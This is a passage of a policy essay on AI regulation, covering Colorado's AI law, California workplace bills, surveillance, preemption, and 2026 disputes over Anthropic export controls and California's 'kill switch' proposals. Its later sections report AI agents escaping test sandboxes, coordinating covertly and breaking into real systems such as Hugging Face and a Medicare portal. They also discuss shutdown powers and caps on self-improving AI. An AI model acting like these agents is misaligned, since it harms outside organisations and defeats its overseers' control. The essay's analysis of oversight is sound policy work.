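On 14 May, before any ruling on that request, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower law. EFF had opposed any weakening of the Act. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the other requirements removed. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps most of the individual rights.

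| EFF's demand | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Yes, but a public posting is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Reasons, and the system's contribution | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | If feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |
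| Impact assessments | Every year | None |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Right to sue under the law | None | None |

The presumption EFF disliked has gone too, but only because the duty it softened no longer exists.

The new law applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Under the old test, it was enough that the system *could* alter the outcome. An employer might now argue that it would have rejected a candidate anyway, so how regulators interpret "materially influences" matters a great deal.

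Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for a narrower presumption about material influence and at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other advocacy groups wanted stronger rules. As of 20 November, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

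Crenshaw also quotes the attorney general's office saying it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and complains that this promise does not bind the office. For EFF, the problem is instead that if the only enforcer is lenient, a person whose employer ignores the law has nowhere else to take a complaint under that law.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor in February 2027. The employer's software scores her application 41 out of 100, and the employer interviews only people who score above 60. The software misread her employment dates and recorded a two-year gap.

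Under SB 26-189, the employer must tell her that it uses such a system, though a prominent link on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. She can also ask for the product's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, and might discover the false gap that way.

She can then have her dates corrected, though she has no right to a different score. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision, looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". An employer with thousands of applicants may reply that reviewing them all isn't commercially reasonable. Even if she wins the review, the job may already be filled.

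She also can't tell from her own file whether the software marks down women who have taken career breaks. The annual assessment under the 2024 Act was supposed to find patterns like that. She could still bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law, and knowing which product scored her would help, but she would have to find the pattern herself.

California's SB 53 gives her none of these rights, even if the vendor built its scoring software on a frontier model. Its duties concern catastrophic risk, and a wrongly scored application isn't a safety incident that the model's developer must report. If SB 53 makes a catastrophe less likely, she benefits along with everyone else. Colorado's law would do nothing about a stolen model or one that helped somebody make a pathogen, so a legislature that wants both kinds of protection has to pass both kinds of law.

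### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" of 2025, and EFF supported it. The bill would have given workers more information about how their employers use AI. In *Trends to Watch in the California Legislature* (2025), Tsukayama wrote that Governor Newsom vetoed it in response to concerns from companies including Uber and Lyft, and that EFF expected to keep working with unions.

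A second version, SB 947, succeeded in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that it bans employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, which no other state does. If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a human must corroborate the output. The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used. It also forbids using software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them.

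Newsom signed SB 947 and AB 1883 in the last days of September. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that AB 1883 restricts workplace tools that collect neural data or recognise emotions, and that SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. In *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, Alajaji (2026) counted both among EFF's victories in a two-year session during which the group followed nearly 100 bills. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that employers had previously faced "literally no rules of the road".

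The reach of both rules depends heavily on the words "solely" and "primarily". If a manager gives a productivity score and a supervisor's notes equal weight, the decision may fall outside both rules, even if the score was decisive. Colorado's test would be more likely to cover that case.

The Denver applicant would also have weaker protection in Los Angeles. California's SB 947 covers discipline and firing, not hiring. The state has separate privacy rules on automated decisions that start on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when a business decides without meaningful human involvement. Under these rules, an employer also doesn't have to offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the software only to assess someone's ability to do the job and the software doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

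### Surveillance

EFF's senior policy analyst, Matthew Guariglia, presented its concerns about government AI to a House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June 2026. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) said EFF opposes using generative AI for mass government surveillance, and cited recent Pentagon demands that Anthropic make its technology available for all purposes, including such surveillance.

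Guariglia's main argument is that surveillance now takes much less work. Following one person used to take many hours, which protected most people regardless of the law. Agencies can now buy location records from data brokers, and AI can combine them with other data. In his example, a model infers that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their engagement with its social media posts and their phone's location during services. No single record proves much, and combining them required no warrant or probable cause.

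He also worries that officials will "rubber-stamp" the results. They may lack the time or interest to check them, and government secrecy keeps the people affected from finding errors. SB 947's corroboration rule has the same problem, though a worker at least gets a notice.

Both of his main remedies would limit the data officials can collect. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed 219 to 199 in 2024, would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. He also wants Congress to reform Section 702, the law under which the National Security Agency compels companies to hand over digital communications. Neither proposal depends on predicting what AI will be able to do, so both should still make sense if the models improve.

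Guariglia is less convincing about frontier models. He told Congress that companies should be free to release them without permission, because hardening insecure government systems can effectively mitigate the new security risks. Better software would help, but he says in his statement that many critical systems get updates slowly and that some "may be entirely unpatchable". Hardening government networks also wouldn't protect a hospital or help against a biological weapon.

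### Where free speech comes first

EFF also opposes some laws about harms that are already happening. Tsukayama told Lima-Strong that EFF has "speech concerns" about rules requiring labels on AI-generated material, because a label might chill expression. She didn't go into detail, but possible examples are a satirist whose audience dismisses a labelled video and a photographer who worries that data embedded in a picture will identify her.

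Supporters think people need help recognising fakes. Tech Policy Press' *California Is Getting Its AI Act Together* praises a law by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that makes large platforms identify AI-generated content and makes phone and camera manufacturers let users embed information about an image's origin. The commentary calls these "critically important tools" against deception. Because embedding is optional for users, the law should worry the photographer less than a compulsory tag would, but platforms must still label the satirist's AI-generated work.

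EFF is firmer on age checks. Tsukayama's 2025 review criticised proposals that would make every internet user prove their age, often by methods that invade privacy, and would force adults to hand over personal information to read lawful material. Newsom nevertheless signed AB 1709 in September 2026. *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans* (Liu and Alajaji, 2026) calls it a functional ban on social media for people under 16. The bill was one of twelve presented as child protection, and EFF supported two of the others.

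A supporter of age checks can reply that a service can't treat children differently if it doesn't know which users are children. In 2025 the Supreme Court also allowed states to require age checks for online pornography. Brennen cautioned that the ruling left open whether states could require them for social media, where he believed courts had blocked the age-check laws passed so far.

Chatbots are the hardest case for EFF. When asked about child-safety bills, including those on chatbots, Tsukayama said EFF had many concerns about censorship, but she didn't name a specific chatbot bill. The Tech Policy Press commentary defends California's chatbot law as a response to immediate harm, because some chatbots had encouraged users to hurt themselves. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reports the failure of a stricter bill that would have banned harmful chats with children outright. EPIC, which also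 defends privacy, asked for stronger rules under Colorado's new chatbot law.

Even when a harm is documented, EFF considers how a law would affect everyone else's privacy and speech before supporting it. Other digital rights advocates sometimes disagree with EFF about those effects.

### The fight over preemption

All these laws depend on Congress leaving states free to pass them. Federal law can override state law, which is called *preemption*. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove this moratorium from the bill.

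Tsukayama described the offer to states as "we're going to override all your laws and replace it with nothing". She expected Congress to need an actual proposal next time, but doubted one would come soon. As a reporter in 2010, she had heard people say a federal privacy law was certain that year. She also argued that states learn from one another's attempts. Brennen's example was that New York's legislators designed the RAISE Act around the objections to SB 1047, and that Wiener then put some of the RAISE Act's provisions into SB 53.

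Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defence bill. EFF wrote to oppose this, and said it would have the same concerns about a standalone bill or an executive order. It argued that a broad moratorium would ignore ordinary Americans "in favor of a few, deep-pocketed companies". Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

AI safety advocates opposed preemption too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt for a technology changing so fast. The Future of Life Institute, which had supported SB 1047, criticised the later executive order as a gift to powerful technology companies, a complaint similar to EFF's.

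Their interests could still diverge. Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard for frontier developers, and said it could then supersede state laws. If that standard replaced only state rules on frontier models, the applicant in Denver would lose nothing. But Congress could offer a frontier standard in exchange for overriding every state AI law. Some safety advocates might accept that deal, and if it passed, she would lose her explanation and human review.

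The best argument for a single national law is that state laws differ. An employer using the same software in Denver and Los Angeles faces two definitions of an automated decision, two sets of notices and different appeal rights. Colorado's law has no exemption for small organisations, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, so EFF's complaint about fixed costs applies here too. But sending a notice and a letter costs far less than the safety tests and audits of a frontier licence. In its own letter, EFF objects specifically to overriding stronger state laws. A federal law that set a minimum and let states add to it would meet that objection, but companies would still face different rules.

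An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the Justice Department's intervention in the Colorado case as consistent with that order. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) goes further and says Polis signed the replacement "likely in response".

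Given its timing, the lawsuit probably sped up Colorado's retreat from the law, but that retreat had already begun under pressure from inside the state. Tsukayama recalled that Polis asked legislators to revisit the law when he signed it in 2024, and that attempts to amend it in 2025 failed only because time ran out. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that his original was "pretty aggressive".

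Tsukayama had warned in July 2025 that the wording of new bills could also weaken regulation. Companies that expected regulation had lobbied effectively, she said, and she would be looking for bills that "sound good on paper" but whose definitions and exemptions leave many people unprotected. In her experience of privacy law, bills that industry says it can accept rarely change what companies do. California's privacy rules show how much a definition can exclude, whoever wrote it. The rules on automated decisions do not apply if a recruiter understands the applicant's score, considers the rest of the applicant's file and has the authority to change the result, even if the recruiter agrees with the software every time.

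## 2026: export controls on Anthropic's models and California's "kill switch" order

In 2024 Tsukayama asked who could order a company to shut down an AI model, a question that was then hypothetical. In June 2026 federal export controls led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. Three months later Governor Newsom asked his officials how California could require a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency.

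### The Pentagon's sanctions

The federal government had used Anthropic's models in classified systems for years when the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred federal agencies and their contractors from doing business with it. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, an EFF post published on 18 June 2026, Tori Noble and Corynne McSherry call the designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public refusal. The same day, EFF and its allies filed a brief supporting a request for the court to rule against the Pentagon without a trial.

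EFF had supported a preliminary injunction in an earlier brief, and the court issued one that kept the sanctions from taking effect. Noble and McSherry estimate that the sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. A preliminary injunction protects a party that seems likely to win, but it doesn't settle the case.

A retaliation claim depends on why officials acted. Any customer may reject a product because it dislikes the terms, so the Pentagon could have bought its AI from another company. Requiring every contractor to avoid Anthropic too is much harder to explain as a purchasing decision, especially when the government's complaint was that it couldn't use the models freely enough. Officials could reply that a supplier able to refuse a mission is a risk in wartime. That would be a reason not to build weapons around Anthropic's models, but hardly a reason to stop a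 contractor from using them to write payroll software.

The retaliation argument doesn't depend on how capable the models are. However dangerous they were, the First Amendment would not let officials punish Anthropic for criticising them. Any restriction would have to be based on the danger. Proof that the models were harmless would make a security rationale look like a pretext, but it wouldn't establish retaliation.

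California had already prepared for such disputes. On 30 March, the Governor of California (2026) told the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company.

### The June export controls

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

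President Trump then issued an executive order imposing export controls that banned foreign nationals from using the new Mythos and Fable models. Noble and McSherry wrote on 18 June that Anthropic had complied by shutting the models down altogether, so the public had been able to use Fable 5 for nine days at most.

A ban by nationality is hard for an online service to apply. It covers a French student in Berkeley as well as a user in Paris, so a company would have to check the citizenship of every customer. That would harm privacy in much the same way as the age checks EFF opposes.

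The interruption was temporary, and by November 2026 the public could use a newer model in the same line, Claude Fable 5.2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked ahead of Google's latest model.

Noble and McSherry think the controls were unjustified from the start. The administration said it feared that people would use the models to find and exploit software flaws, but Noble and McSherry call this "hardly a new feat" for a language model. They argue that even if Mythos was a modest improvement, competitors were already catching up, so nothing about it was "so uniquely dangerous" that it needed special controls. They also accuse Anthropic of feeding public anxiety by initially describing Mythos as too dangerous to release.

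They point out that other companies with similar models faced only a voluntary scheme, in which the government encouraged them to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House later announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. Without access to the tests, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them equally to a company they dislike.

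### Was Mythos only a modest improvement?

Finding a flaw means noticing that a program mishandles some input. An attacker then has to exploit the flaw by turning it into a working break-in, which usually takes much more skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considered the two abilities separately in its June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much finding flaws had improved in practice.

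Noble and McSherry are therefore partly right about finding flaws, but "modest" understates the gain in exploiting them. But the same estimate supports their prediction about competitors. If Mythos Preview was seven months early in April, other companies should reach its level by about November.

UK AISI's tests are consistent with that. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By July, even the open model Kimi K3 could occasionally take over a network of that kind. On 1 December, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, in which the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network unaided in every run they completed.

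That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, UK AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk under its own safety rules.

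Noble and McSherry were right that Mythos wouldn't be unique for long, which is a good argument against controlling only one company. But it doesn't show that this hacking ability is safe. If several companies can sell a skilled hacker's work for the price of a hotel room, the government could treat them equally by lifting the controls on Anthropic or by putting requirements on all of them.

An AI safety advocate would choose the second, perhaps with compulsory testing before release. EFF's criteria don't obviously rule that out. Noble and McSherry want AI policy to respond to real risk, reflect how the technology works, and burden people no more than public safety requires. They also criticise the administration for cutting back rules on "the most serious AI threats", such as AI-enabled attacks on government systems. A month of testing for every model with strong hacking ability could plausibly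 meet all three criteria.

A temporary lead in capability can still matter a great deal. In seven months, a bank or a software company can find and fix many flaws before criminals get similar tools, which was the purpose of Anthropic's restricted release in April. Export controls that make the company switch the models off for everyone also take them away from defenders, so the controls look poor even as security policy, whatever the administration's motives were.

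### AI agents break into real systems

Other hacking in mid-2026 was unintentional. Developers test hacking skill by putting an *agent*, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, into a closed practice network and telling it to break in. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in several cases agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments, reached the internet and attacked other companies.

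In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hiscott and colleagues, writing for the Center for AI Safety, report that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and according to *Information Age* the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

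Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

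These events quickly changed the politics of AI. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders endorsed Amodei's call to slow development. Kuang reports that Trump called the demands a "conspiracy".

### Newsom's order and EFF's reply

Newsom acted on 18 September. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to the law:

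- putting independent verifiers inside the large frontier developers' labs to carry out regular audits
- having independent experts verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- making developers report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent kind

The order, which did not create a kill switch, set deadlines for two laws Newsom had signed earlier that month. Under one, the agency must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The other creates a state registry of AI auditors, and the agency must complete its first tasks under that law by 1 December 2027.

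EFF replied the same day. Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), including Tsukayama, welcomed the order in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* as a way for California to lead "a much-needed dialogue". This was a friendlier response to catastrophe-driven policy than EFF gave in 2023, though welcoming a discussion does not amount to supporting a kill switch. They also said the most immediate concerns "are not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence", and gave priority to the harms that biased automated decisions already cause in areas such as employment.

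By then it had become harder to separate present harm from science fiction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were real and, in the ordinary sense of the word, rogue, though they weren't superintelligent. In 2025 EFF had urged the government to ask whether a harm was documented or speculative, and these break-ins were documented. The Medicare breach also threatened privacy, one of EFF's oldest concerns. Newsom's order also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, a danger that doesn't require a rogue AI.

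An advocate can also argue from these incidents that more capable agents will presumably be harder to contain and better at avoiding notice. The companies already had strong reasons to keep their agents contained, and Newsom wrote that some of the hacking went undetected for months.

EFF can answer that its claim was about the *most* immediate concerns. Automated decisions about homes and jobs affect people every day, while the known break-ins did limited damage. Anthropic's four break-ins also began with a badly configured test, a kind of mistake that security engineers already know how to prevent.

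Existing law may cover the rest. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for the attacks its agents carried out, as Khari Johnson reports in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The legislature had not yet passed any of the new proposals, so Bonta presumably has to rely on existing laws. EFF recommended that approach in 2023.

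EFF's ranking of harms may well be right if one counts the people affected so far. The "sci-fi" label is much harder to defend, because it leaves out the incidents that prompted the order. A lawsuit against OpenAI is a good remedy for Hugging Face, which survived the attack, but it would be a poor one if a similar agent shut down a power grid.

### The November recommendations on shutdowns

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich. A third, the former White House technology official Jason Goldman, had said in the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), that one of the hardest questions was whether anyone could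 reliably shut a model down.

According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), developers would have to write a plan for containing a dangerous model, have it verified, and be able to shut the model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson explains that this power is for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

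The events of June show why the procedure matters. A governor who disliked a company could declare an emergency as easily as a president can impose export controls. Under the March 2024 version of SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court first. A court may be too slow to approve a shutdown when an agent is attacking a hospital, but a judge could review the order within a day or two and lift it if officials had no good reason for it.

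EFF's concerns about speech and government control are much stronger when officials shut down a public service than when they stop a test. Many of the 2026 break-ins involved agents that developers were running in tests, and stopping a test inconveniences hardly anyone but the developer. Shutting down a public service would cut off millions of people who use it to write, study or run a business. A law could make orders against public services harder to get than orders against tests.

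A kill switch is useful only when someone knows there is an emergency, so it would not have helped with the attacks that went unnoticed for months. The proposals on reporting and auditing may do more good. The report recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

### Outside audits

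Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. Developers would not need a licence, as they would have under the system EFF opposed in 2023. But the rules could come close to licensing developers if a model had to pass its audit before release.

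EFF has long worried that large companies will capture their regulators, and the same concern applies to auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs keep working with them. The report suggests the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, although auditors would still depend on the labs for access.

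Small developers have more reason to worry about the standards, which the governor's office says "all AI companies must follow". If a new law lacked a revenue threshold like SB 53's, start-ups would face the kind of fixed cost that EFF has complained about since 2023.

The report also brings back Tsukayama's favourite part of SB 1047, the public computing cluster CalCompute. It recommends funding the cluster with a surcharge on the fees companies pay their auditors. Companies can't attach conditions to a surcharge as they might to a donation, so CalCompute would have some of the independence she wanted. The surcharge may not raise much money. A hypothetical 10% surcharge on $100 million of audit fees would bring in $10 million, a tenth of what Anderljung and colleagues thought a single frontier training run cost in 2023.

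### A cap on automated AI research

The most contested recommendation concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Safety advocates fear that each model would help build a better one faster than people could check the results. The report proposes that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state get standby authority to cap such work once it creates a material risk of catastrophe. It does "not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

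The campaign group AI Special Session disagrees. In its appeal *Newsom*, it argues that the technology moves faster than government and that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. It wants Governor Newsom to call the legislature into a special session to pass the recommendations and a cap that takes effect immediately.

This repeats the disagreement of 2023, but among people who all accept that the risk is serious. A standby power avoids restricting useful research on the basis of a forecast. But it works only if officials can recognise a material risk in time, and they would rely largely on what the labs disclosed. An immediate cap doesn't need that judgement, but somebody would have to set the limit with little evidence about which level is safe.

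Newsom had not called a special session by 26 November. He told reporters he was "ready to go" but needed legislative leaders to agree, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). On 1 December he said he would instead issue another executive order the following week, to let agencies start preparing for bills that had not yet passed. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, he said in KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

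Some lawmakers want to go further than the report. On 7 December they introduced a package of bills that would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have a separate bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as an attempt to slow AI development. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to self-improving AI. The labs would file monthly safety reports for independent verification, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

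A limit on five known companies would be easier to enforce than the blanket limits on computing power that EFF warned against in 2023, but it would be hard to decide what counts as automated research. Asking a model to fix one line of training code is ordinary programming, and having it plan and run a thousand experiments overnight is clearly automated research, but most of the labs' work probably falls in between.

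A cap on the share of computing power a lab could use for self-improvement would also favour the largest labs. Under a 10% limit, a lab with a million chips could use 100,000 of them, while one with 200,000 could use only 20,000.
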